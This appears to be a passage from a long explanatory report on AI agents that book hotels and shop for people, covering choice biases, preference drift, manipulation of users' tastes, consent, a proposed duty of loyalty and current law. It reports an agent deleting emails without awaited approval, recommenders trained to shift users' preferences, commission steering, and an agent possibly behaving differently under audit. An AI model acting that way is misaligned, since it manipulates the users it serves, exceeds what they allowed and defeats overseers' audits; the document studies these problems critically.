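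Because ACES has no particular user, most of these results can't show whether a choice was wrong. An "Overall Pick" tag may be useful information, and on a real site the top row may hold better products. But some tests did have a right answer. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15% of the time. In a later version of the study, Allouah and colleagues report that agents have improved on such simple tasks.

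*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) presents a similar tool, ABxLab, and uses it to test 17 models on choices between two products. GPT-5 was 62 percentage points more likely to pick a product because of a higher rating. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, almost always picked whichever product it had viewed first.

The researchers also added short nudges to the listings, such as "This product is a best seller!" When both products had the same price and rating, nudges raised the chance of selection by roughly 10 to 60 points for 14 of the 17 models, including 53 points for GPT-5. A comparison group of people saw only ordinary pairs, in which prices and ratings could differ, and the effect on them was 10 points. On those pairs, the effect was 13 points for GPT-5 and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4, so some models were close to people and others were far more suggestible. A user also loses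 little when an agent follows a best-seller label if the products are otherwise equally good, which is another reason to measure the utility lost.

ABxLab's tests of user profiles are more worrying for a traveller. Once a profile stated a preference, the agents followed it almost regardless of anything else. A traveller who would pay €3 to save a minute's walk might truthfully write "I care about price". An agent that followed this preference in the same way would book Hotel A, although the traveller would rather pay €30 more for B.

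All of these models are old by December 2026 standards, and newer studies find weaker order effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, on average. Most were almost unaffected by position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people showed more position bias than AI agents when choosing independently.

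An agent that compares the options on a short list fairly can still be influenced by the order of a long list if it stops searching too soon. The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* (2026) often solved a purchasing problem on a neutral site but chose differently when the site steered them. Failed attempts often ended after the agent had compared only a few visible products. A test of a hotel agent should therefore include long lists where the best hotel is on the third page.

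### Why a model update can change what the agent buys

When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases in ACES shifted substantially between products, and its preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. *Agent Visibility Is Model-Dependent*, a marketing article from Agile Brand Guide, reports that in the later version of the study, the Fitbit Inspire's share of fitness-watch choices rose from about 45% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1.

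The request for a good watch for a typical person doesn't specify how to weigh price against ratings or brand. The model fills that gap with tendencies it acquired in training, and a new version may have different ones. Similarly, "somewhere near the conference" doesn't specify how to weigh price against distance. If the old model acts as though saving a minute's walk is worth €3 and its replacement acts as though it is worth €6, the booking changes from Hotel B to Hotel C, even though the traveller and the hotels haven't changed.

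A separate preference model offers some protection because it keeps the traveller's trade-offs unchanged when the language model changes. But the protection is incomplete if the language model also scores the listings, since a new version may rate the same listing differently for quietness. The provider should keep the 20 held-back pairs out of the traveller's profile and rerun the test before letting an updated agent spend money.

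### When simulated users can help

Repeating the test with real people after every update is expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. *EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked such a simulation against people. The simulated households decided whether to let an energy system change their heating, cooling, car charging and other electricity use for an hour. The researchers had 584 people play the same characters and judge plans from three of the energy systems.

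People accepted 26% of the plans from a conventional controller, 45% from an existing AI agent and 72% from the researchers' own agent. The simulated users ranked the three systems in the same order, and their acceptance rates differed from people's by an average of 5.3 percentage points. That error is small compared with the gaps between these systems, but it would be too large to distinguish two agents three points apart.

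The comparison covered overall acceptance rates, so it doesn't show that the simulation can predict one person's decisions. The people were also playing assigned characters, so it shows that people and the model interpret a role in similar ways, but not that real households would accept the same plans.

Simulated users are most useful when the developer needs to know the right answer exactly. If the developer gives a simulated traveller a fixed value of w, they can calculate the utility lost on every booking and check whether the agent learns w from the traveller's answers. Simulations can also cover thousands of cases that would be slow or expensive to stage with people, such as a payment that fails halfway through a booking.

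The simulated traveller should sometimes be inconsistent or indifferent, because agents like Fell's are more decisive than people. The language model that plays the traveller should be different from the one that runs the agent, since two copies of the same model may agree only because they fill gaps in the same way. Before relying on a simulation to choose between two versions of an agent, the developer should check that a small group of real travellers, judging their own trips, ranks them in the same order.

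## Handling preferences that change or that the agent itself changes

An agent that passes a test in January can fail by summer because the traveller's preferences have changed. Suppose the traveller has a baby in March. Before the birth, they would pay €2 a night for a walk one minute shorter, so Hotel A was best. Afterwards, they sleep badly, want to get back to the room quickly and would pay €6, so Hotel C is best. An agent that relies on last year's answers will keep booking Hotel A with high confidence.

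Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences change with age, with states such as hunger or lack of money, and through choosing itself. After a choice, people often value what they picked more and what they rejected less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. A hotel agent has to deal with several kinds of change:

| Cause | Example | What the data show |
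|---|---|---|
| Tastes drift | The new parent wants shorter walks on every trip | Errors in the same direction, trip after trip |
| The situation changes | The parent wants a short walk only when the baby comes along | Errors on family trips, good predictions on solo ones |
| The agent shapes tastes | After ten chain hotels picked by the agent, the traveller prefers chains | Fewer and fewer errors, as the traveller moves towards the agent's choices |

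Agents often apply a preference where it doesn't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness, then gave them professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. Depending on the model, these memories led the models to choose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined the 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so everyday rates are probably lower.

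It is hard to tell whether the agent changed a traveller's preferences or whether those preferences drifted on their own. The agent picked the hotels the traveller stayed in, and nobody knows what they would have come to like otherwise. With many users, a comparison group can help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked with an AI every day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal conversations, the share who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned other subjects, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. Without the second group, the rise could have been mistaken for a general change in attitudes.

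A hotel provider could run a similar comparison by giving some randomly chosen users a shortlist instead of a booking and checking a year later whether the two groups' tastes differ. User complaints are a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that tailored its advice to people's circumstances changed their decisions without detectably changing how they rated it.

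### Letting old answers fade

Agents usually handle drift by giving recent answers more weight. Suppose the traveller took one trip a month. Each of the twelve trips before the birth suggests that w is €2, and each of the three since suggests €6. The agent takes a weighted average, in which a trip's weight halves after a fixed time.

| Time for the weight to halve | Estimate of w | Hotel booked | Trips' worth of evidence |
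|---|---|---|---|
| Never | €2.80 | B | 15 |
| 12 months | €3.10 | B | 14 |
| 3 months | €4.06 | B | 8 |
| 1 month | €5.50 | C | 3 |

Only the fastest forgetting leads the agent to the right hotel. But its estimate is then about as noisy as an average of three trips, so a single trip paid for by the company could skew it.

A Gaussian process can forget in a similar way. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, multiply the kernel by

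(1 − ε)^(|t₁ − t₂|/2)

where t₁ and t₂ are the times of two answers and ε is the speed of change. With time in months and ε at about 0.11, the factor halves every year. In the earlier example, one "A over B" answer gave a 67% chance of the same answer again. With this factor, the chance falls to 58% after a year and 54% after two. The model's uncertainty grows back as the answer ages, so an agent that asks when it is uncertain will eventually return to the question without needing a separate rule.

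In tests on artificial and real data, gradually forgetting old data did better than discarding everything at regular intervals, and both did much better than treating old and new data alike. Bogunovic and colleagues also proved that if the function keeps changing at a fixed rate, no method can reduce its average loss to zero, so an agent will always lag a little behind a person whose tastes keep changing.

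Forgetting everything at the same rate is wasteful if only some preferences have changed. The baby may have changed how the traveller feels about walking but not their dislike of chain hotels. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, therefore forget selectively. Their software keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

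If the running average of prediction errors is 0.1 and the next error is 0.6, the average rises to 0.45, and the software starts trying unfamiliar options more often for that user. An error above the running average also makes the software less certain about the combination of features behind the failed prediction, while it stays confident about the rest.

Researchers tested selective forgetting by having models pick which AI-written answer would suit each of 1,500 people, after artificially changing some people's preferences. With moderate changes, selective forgetting scored 4 points higher than always picking the predicted favourite, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything equally. When preferences stayed the same, it did about as well as picking the favourite. Models that never updated did worse than random choice. The researchers made the changes partial, which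 is the kind their method is designed to handle, so its advantage might be smaller with real changes in taste.

### Noticing a sudden change and asking about it

A birth happens on a particular day, so an agent can also look for a date when the traveller's choices changed. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) develops a test for such a change that uses only a person's choices. Suppose the traveller picked A over B until March, which requires w to be below 2.31, and has since picked C over B, which requires w to be above 5. No single value of w fits all these choices, but a value that changed in March does. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) uses a statistical model in which a person switches between hidden states that each produce different choices. It detected changes in Spotify playlists and used them to improve recommendations.

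A few wrong predictions can be enough reason for the agent to ask whether a traveller's tastes have changed. Suppose the agent normally predicts 90% of choices correctly, and there is a 2% chance that the traveller's tastes have changed since it last checked. If they have, it predicts only 50% correctly. One wrong prediction raises the probability of a change to 9%, two in a row to 34%, and three to 72%. Waiting for a third could mean another bad hotel, so the agent should ask after the second.

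A good question for an assistant to ask would be "You chose closer hotels on your last two trips. Was that just for those trips, or do you want it from now on?" The answer would show whether the user's taste or only their situation has changed, which the assistant might otherwise need months of bookings to learn. An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should remember which questions its user has already answered and repeat one only if it sees evidence of a change. When an established pattern stops being reliable, the assistant should go back to suggesting actions instead of carrying them out.

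Occasional questions are worthwhile even when nothing surprising has happened, as they were for Ou's policy gateway. If the agent always books a quiet room, it will never learn from the bookings that the traveller has stopped caring about noise.

Agents that store preferences as text also have to remove outdated ones. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a simulated user who stops eating spicy food and pork. A memory that kept rewriting a summary crossed out the old preferences, while one that retrieved past records kept bringing them up. But *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can turn a mild preference into a strong one, even when the user's preference hasn't changed. A traveller's "likes a short walk when the baby is there" might become "prefers short walks" and then "insists on hotels next to the venue". Keeping the traveller's original words,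 with dates, lets the agent check its summary against them.

### How software steers its users

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, examine software whose reward depends on what its user does, such as clicking or buying. They describe four ways in which it can get the user to act:

- **Coercion** removes options or attaches conditions to them. A travel agent might refuse to show prices until the traveller shares their contacts.
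- **Deception** misrepresents an option, for example by calling a taxi ride a walk.
- **Trading** offers something that benefits both sides, such as a good hotel that also pays the provider a commission.
- **Nudging** uses people's habits and biases without changing what the options are worth, for example by selecting breakfast in advance.

Using an agent repeatedly can also change what the user wants or believes, even if the software only optimizes for the next click. A traveller whose agent shows only hotels above €150 may conclude that Vienna has nothing cheaper. They will then accept a higher price, even though their tastes haven't changed.

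Software that learns from clicks by trial and error can find and exploit a user's weakness without anyone having designed it to. Burr and colleagues expect the greatest danger where satisfying a desire strengthens it, as when one video leads to another. Booking a holiday usually satisfies the need and ends the interaction, so a hotel agent has less opportunity to create a compulsion than a video feed or an agent that shops for its user all year.

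### When changing the user pays

An agent rewarded for its user's satisfaction can raise its score by changing what satisfies them. Suppose the traveller rates guesthouses 7 out of 10 and chain hotels 6, but would get used to chains after ten stays and then rate them 9. Guesthouses would earn the agent more over ten trips (70 points against 60), but chains would earn more over twenty (150 against 140). An agent trained to maximise its score over twenty trips would therefore book chains from the start, even if nobody intended it to manipulate the traveller.

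*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this incentive with simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with certain other tastes were easier to engage because they chose more predictably. After each choice, users shifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current tastes.

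A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users away from their original tastes and into one region of the circle. A recommender that considered only the next choice had the same but much weaker effect.

The researchers then tried to predict such shifts before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on 7,500 records of simulated users' past choices and used it to estimate how a new recommender would change users' tastes. For comparison, they estimated how tastes would change under random suggestions, which stood in for having no recommender. Finally, they trained a recommender whose choices also had to score well by the users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed with random suggestions.

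| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, scored by all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender scored best on the measure companies usually track, but its choices had no value according to the preferences users had at the start. Using all three measures reduced engagement by about 30%. These figures come from training with the simulation's true rules. When the researchers trained on the learned model instead, the three scores still totaled 15.5, compared with 3.4 without the extra measures.

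Carroll and colleagues designed their experiment to reward manipulation, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate users. The remedy also penalises harmless changes in preferences. If a hotel agent had to satisfy a traveller's original tastes, it would keep steering them towards hotels that involve long walks, even after they became a parent.

### Which version of the user should the agent serve?

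*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against something Alice asked for.

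In their model, the reward for an action a depends on the user's state of mind θ, which the agent's actions can change. An agent could maximise either of these sums over time:

- judged by the user at each moment: Σ R(θₜ, aₜ)
- judged by the user at the start: Σ R(θ₀, aₜ)

Maximising either sum can go badly wrong. Bob objects to conspiracy theories, so showing him one costs the agent 100 points. But it also turns him into a believer, and the agent then earns 100 points for each one it shows him. Under the first sum, the agent's total is positive from the third theory onwards. Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An agent that maximises the second sum would push him into it and keep him there, because the original Derek would have approved.

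The paper compares eight possible goals and finds a flaw in each:

| What the agent aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It pays to make the user easier to satisfy |
| Approval by the user at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Approval by the user at the start | The user can't change their mind |
| Approval by the user as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help them become better than that, and may still push them into things they regret |
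| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be almost nothing the agent can do |
| Satisfaction with the next action only | Clickbait still works, and the agent can't plan |
| Approval by one version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick that version |
| Only what every version prefers to the agent doing nothing | Often, no action qualifies |

Measuring an agent's influence on someone's preferences requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline is unclear for a hotel agent, because without the agent the traveller would probably use a booking site, whose rankings also shape what people come to want.

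#### Current wishes, considered wishes or good assistance

The simplest approach is to serve the user's current preferences. The new parent gets the close hotel, and nobody has to decide whether their old or new preferences are the real ones. But the agent may have created the preference it is serving. Bob does want conspiracy theories by the end, and some people in Fell's study adopted their agent's opinions after reading them.

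An agent could instead serve the preferences its user would endorse on reflection, with better information and time to think. This works well when people change their minds because they learn something. A parent who wants a charming guesthouse would presumably reconsider on hearing that it has four flights of stairs and no lift. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that some changes don't come from learning. The parent now values a minute at €6 instead of €2 because their life has changed, not because they are better informed, and reflection doesn't show which value is right.

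Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an agent should follow norms that suit its role and are agreed by the people it affects. By their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or pretend a hard choice has an obvious answer. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and it takes other people into account. They accept that maximising a learned utility can be reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning travel, where people readily trade cost against comfort, but they object to applying the same method across a person's whole life.

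The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what influence counts as manipulation. A norm against manipulation is useful only if someone can answer that, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the answer isn't obvious. Until the people affected agree on norms, the companies that sell the agents will mostly write them.

The role-based view is still the best guide for a hotel agent, because its rules don't depend on identifying the traveller's true self. The agent should follow current requests, and its developer shouldn't train it to maximise satisfaction over many trips. An instruction like Alice's deserves extra weight because she gave it expecting to be tempted later. The agent could remind her of it and wait a day before lifting it, which leaves the final decision with her.

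### One agent for a household

Some apparent changes of taste occur because two people share an account. If an account is used to book cheap, distant hotels in some months and expensive, central ones in others, two people may be taking turns using it. An and colleagues recommend that a shared assistant keep each person's preferences separate from the method for reconciling them. If the assistant doesn't know what one person wants, it should ask them. If it doesn't know who an action will affect, it should wait. If people disagree, it can point out the disagreement, suggest a compromise that is easy to reverse, or follow a rule the household has agreed on.

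The standard method of reconciling preferences is to add them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports this. If everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs, and the agent must prefer whatever they all prefer, then its utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Suppose one parent values a minute's walk at €1 and the other at €6. If the agent weights them equally, it should book Hotel B, by the same calculation as when it was unsure which value applied to a single traveller. Asking the traveller could have settled that uncertainty, but the parents would still disagree after the agent asked them.

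The weights can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If the first parent makes 80% of the requests and the agent learns from all the requests as if one person had made them, it will book Hotel A, which is €56 a night worse for the second parent than Hotel C. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that without an explicit rule for conflicts, language models may favour whoever writes more assertively or has a role that comes up more often.

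Equal weights still give the richer parent more influence when the agent measures preferences in euros, because that parent can offer more for each minute. Adding preferences together can also hide serious harm to one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss alternatives such as giving someone a veto or prioritizing the people most affected. If one parent uses a wheelchair, step-free access should be a firm requirement.

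People in a household may also want sole control of some settings. In design workshops described in *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), one participant wanted to lock their settings so that their sister couldn't change them, while a child wanted a shared screen where everyone could suggest films. Labelling each preference with its owner's name may not stop an agent from mixing them up. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that agents sometimes applied one user's preferences to another, despite such labels and instructions not to. When one parent travels alone, the software should therefore withhold the other's profile from the agent.

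## Consent, loyalty and responsibility for mistakes

Keeping separate profiles for two parents does little to help a parent who never agreed to the agent. Most people set up an agent with a few taps on a permission screen, and those taps count as consent only if the person understood what they were agreeing to.

### What a user has to understand

When Muse launched in the UK on 24 November, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law there, said that users of personal agents need the right information from suppliers, both when they sign up and while they use the agent (CMA, 2026). It said users should understand what could happen if they give the agent more access to their information or more freedom to act. It also said the terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

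In the hotel example, a few questions would show whether the traveller has understood:

| Subject | Question | Answer from someone who has understood |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Can the agent book a non-refundable room without asking? | "Yes, up to €450 in total" |
| Data | What does it read besides my travel plans? | "All my email, including what colleagues send me" |
| Provider's income | Who gains if it books Hotel C instead of B? | "The provider, by €4 a night" |
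| Withdrawal | What happens if I switch it off tonight? | "It stops, but I have to cancel the room myself" |

The third answer assumes the 10% commission from the earlier example. Tapping "Allow" doesn't show that a user understands any of this. A provider could ask one of these questions before granting a large permission, as a nurse asks a patient to repeat the instructions for a medicine.

The user needs a real chance to refuse. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If an agent can book a hotel only when it has access to the user's whole inbox, the user has to consent to far more access than the booking requires.

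People who let an agent read their messages can't consent on behalf of those who write to them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, warns that these correspondents probably don't know that an agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools extracted. They dropped the plan after the regulator told them that it would break the GDPR.

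### Permission for actions nobody can list

A traveller who approves three nights at Hotel B for €420 can see nearly everything they are agreeing to, but one who tells the agent to "handle my work trips this year" can't, because nobody knows yet which trips there will be or what will go wrong on them.

Suppose the agent makes 40 bookings under this instruction, each for up to €450 and each with a 2% chance of being one the traveller would have refused. The chance of at least one unwanted booking is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. The traveller can't predict which trip will go wrong, but they can understand that a bad booking is more likely than not and that the agent can spend at most €18,000. They can consent to a spending limit and an error rate without knowing every possible outcome, as patients do when they consent to surgery, but only if the provider knows the error rate and discloses it.

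A spending limit can't contain all the consequences of using an agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), points out that an agent with access to many accounts can work out things the user never disclosed, such as an illness, money trouble or their immigration status. The agent may also accept a website's terms and conditions without asking, so a single permission can lead to contracts the user has never seen.

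A standing authority is easier to defend if it is narrow and expires. The traveller could allow the agent to handle work trips for three months, with access to one email folder, and review what it did before renewing that authority. The CMA similarly suggests that people start slowly and check their settings regularly.

An agent may fail to follow even clear instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It deleted emails without her consent, and a better permission screen wouldn't have prevented that.

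### Does wide delegation reduce autonomy?

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes a classic argument against letting others choose for us. Mill thought that people exercise their judgement only by making choices, and that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He wrote that someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs no ability except imitation.

The argument is weak against delegating one hotel booking, but stronger against an agent that also picks the user's news, meals and presents and replies to their friends, because the user may then rarely have to work out what they care about.

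Defenders of delegation can reply that handing over a choice is itself an autonomous choice. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. On this view, choosing the discipline of a monastery does not by itself make someone less autonomous. A traveller who lets an agent choose hotels in order to spend more time with their children has decided what deserves their attention, and forbidding the delegation would override that decision.

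Mill saw a limit to this kind of reply. He argued that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Delegating to an agent is far milder because the user can take the choices back. But someone who has let an agent manage their pension for ten years may not know how to manage it themselves, even if they have the right to take over.

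The reply also assumes that the person decides freely how much to delegate, but the agent can influence that decision. Altshuler and Sarne's investment agent picked safer stocks partly so that people would entrust more money to it. An agent could also ask "Shall I handle all of these from now on?" just after an especially good booking. Even if the user agreed voluntarily to each such request, they might end up delegating more in total than they would have chosen.

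Shops and platforms already shape people's choices without agents. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, warns that agents could let platforms control what people do as well as what they see. She also thinks that truly independent agents could help people get past manipulative designs and find better deals. So whether wide delegation increases or reduces a person's autonomy depends a good deal on whose interests the agent serves.

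### Who gains when the agent chooses badly

A commission gives the provider a reason to prefer hotels that pay it over equally priced hotels that don't. Advertising gives the provider a reason to favour sponsors and to collect more data than a task needs. A platform that sells its own goods gains when the agent chooses them.

Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as an example. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on a person's shopping history. The service gives shoppers more products to choose from, but Amazon gets data on what they buy from its competitors and has a reason to steer them towards its advertising partners. The brief offers no evidence that Amazon steers shoppers, but they would struggle to tell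 because they can't see how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

The preference model creates another temptation, because it shows what the user is willing to pay. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of setting each person's price using data about them. If a traveller would pay €3 to avoid a minute's walk, Hotel B at €140 beats Hotel A by the equivalent of €9. If Hotel B knew this, it could charge almost €149 and still get the booking. An agent that always picks the best hotel could therefore still cost its user money by revealing the user's preferences.

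### The case for a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure, such as a provider revealing its commissions, helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative they can switch to. An agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected. They therefore propose a duty of loyalty, an obligation to put the user's interests before the provider's, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

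The duty would fall on the companies that develop and run the agent, because software isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Existing agency law, which governs people who act for others, probably wouldn't impose the duty on these companies, because the user doesn't directly control what they do. A legislature or regulator would have to create it.

The proposal has four main obligations:

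1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's choices, such as a referral fee.
2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
3. Use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

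The duty would apply only while the agent acts for a user and only within the task the user delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to start with health care and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. The duty would therefore not at first cover one of their own examples of disloyalty, a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.

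#### Cost

Commissions can pay for a free agent, and a strict duty of loyalty might force its provider to charge users instead. At a 10% commission, someone who spends ten nights a year in rooms costing €140 a night brings in €140 a year, so a subscription would have to cost about €12 a month to replace that income. The median respondent in Wheeler and colleagues' survey would pay $5 a month for an agent.

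But a provider can remove much of the conflict without giving up commissions. If every hotel paid a flat €14 a night, the provider would earn as much from Hotel B as before and nothing extra from Hotel C. The provider would still have a reason to ignore hotels that refused to pay, so users would need to know which hotels had refused.

#### Vagueness

"The user's best interests" is hard to apply when the agent can only estimate them. In the earlier commission example, Hotel C was expected to be €12 a night worse for the traveller than Hotel B, but it could still have been the best hotel for them. Nobody could tell from the booking alone whether the agent was disloyal or unlucky. It is also unclear whether €12 a night is a material harm.

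A more precise test is whether the agent would have picked the same hotel if both had paid the same commission. This separates disloyalty from poor judgement, since an agent that books C in both cases may be bad at its job but isn't influenced by the commission.

#### Auditing

An auditor could run this test by changing the commissions and repeating the searches, much as Allouah and colleagues varied product listings. If the higher commission raised Hotel C's share of bookings from 10% to 12%, the auditor would need roughly 3,800 searches under each commission to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A traveller who makes 40 bookings a year has too little data for this test, but a regulator with access to the system could run enough searches.

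The test would miss some forms of steering. The provider might leave non-paying hotels off the list before the agent sees it, or the agent might behave differently when it detects an audit. Inspectors would therefore also need access to the search system and real booking records.

Lawsuits by users are a weak substitute, as Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because each loss is small and the user usually can't see it. Auditing is difficult, which is a good reason to have a regulator do it but hardly justifies having no duty at all.

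### The law in December 2026

The rules below all apply to companies, but some cover the provider of a person's own agent and others cover only the businesses that the agent deals with.

| Rule | Status | Provider of a consumer's agent | Shops and platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | In force | Covered | Covered |
| US AI AGENT Act | A bill | Covered when the agent deals with large platforms | Platforms with more than 50 million US customers |
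| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Unclear | Covered when they make significant automated decisions about people |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Probably not covered | Online platforms, except those of small companies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | Probably not covered | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |

#### United Kingdom

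The UK has no special law for AI agents. In March 2026, the regulator, the CMA, published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research report on how agents could affect people and how existing law applies. Under the guidance published with it, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the software. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

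Most of the guidance concerns agents that work for a shop, such as one that handles refunds. But one example is a service whose agent asks people what they want and finds the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers. In another example, an agent finds hotels in much the same way and then pays for the booking.

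The November statement makes clear that consumer law covers personal agents such as Muse, so British users have a right to clear information and fair terms. Meta changed its terms to make them fairer after talks with the CMA, which is still reviewing how Muse works in practice. Consumer law doesn't impose a general duty of loyalty, since a provider can treat its customers fairly and still have interests of its own.

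#### United States

The AI AGENT Act comes closer to such a duty. It would give people a right of delegation, requiring large platforms to let a user's chosen agent shop or change account settings on the same terms as the user. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require agents, and in effect their providers, to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow the user's instructions and expectations, and act with ordinary care. They couldn't use the user's data for advertising. The June draft also prevents providers from escaping these duties through their terms of service or "any form of user consent", such as tapping "Agree".

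This protects people who don't read the terms, but it also overrides the choice of people who understand them and would accept a biased agent if it were free. The draft does let providers charge users a fee.

The bill covers agents that enter a platform through a special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. According to the U.S. Senate record, Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, with no other sponsor listed, and it went to the commerce committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

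For now, Americans must rely on older laws. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to agents, but say it is unclear whether regulators will enforce them.

#### European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

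A bank automatically refusing a loan is the obvious example of a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. An agent's booking has a legal effect too, because it creates a contract. But Article 22 mainly addresses decisions that organisations make about people, and it isn't clear whether it covers a purchase that someone asked software to make for them. The UK loosened its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

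Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The law defines an online platform as a service that makes information from its users available to the public, as a marketplace does, so an agent that privately picks a room for one traveller probably doesn't count. The traveller can find out how a large booking site ranks its hotels, but these articles probably give them no right to learn how their own agent chose among them.

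### When the agent buys the wrong suitcase

Suppose the traveller tells an agent to buy a cabin suitcase for no more than £120. The agent orders a much larger one for £160 and pays with the traveller's stored credit card. The listing was accurate, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered.

| Claim | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| User against the shop | Whatever the returns policy allows | A refund for any reason, within 14 days of delivery |
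| User against the card issuer | Strong only if the payment was unauthorised, which is doubtful | The same |
| User against the agent's provider | Depends mostly on the terms of service | Reasonable care and skill, if the user pays for the service |
| Shop against the user | The price, if the order counts as the user's | The same, unless the user cancels |
| Card issuer against the user | The amount charged, if the user authorised it | The same |
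| Provider against the user | Can rely on limits in its terms | Can rely on them only if they are fair |

#### The shop

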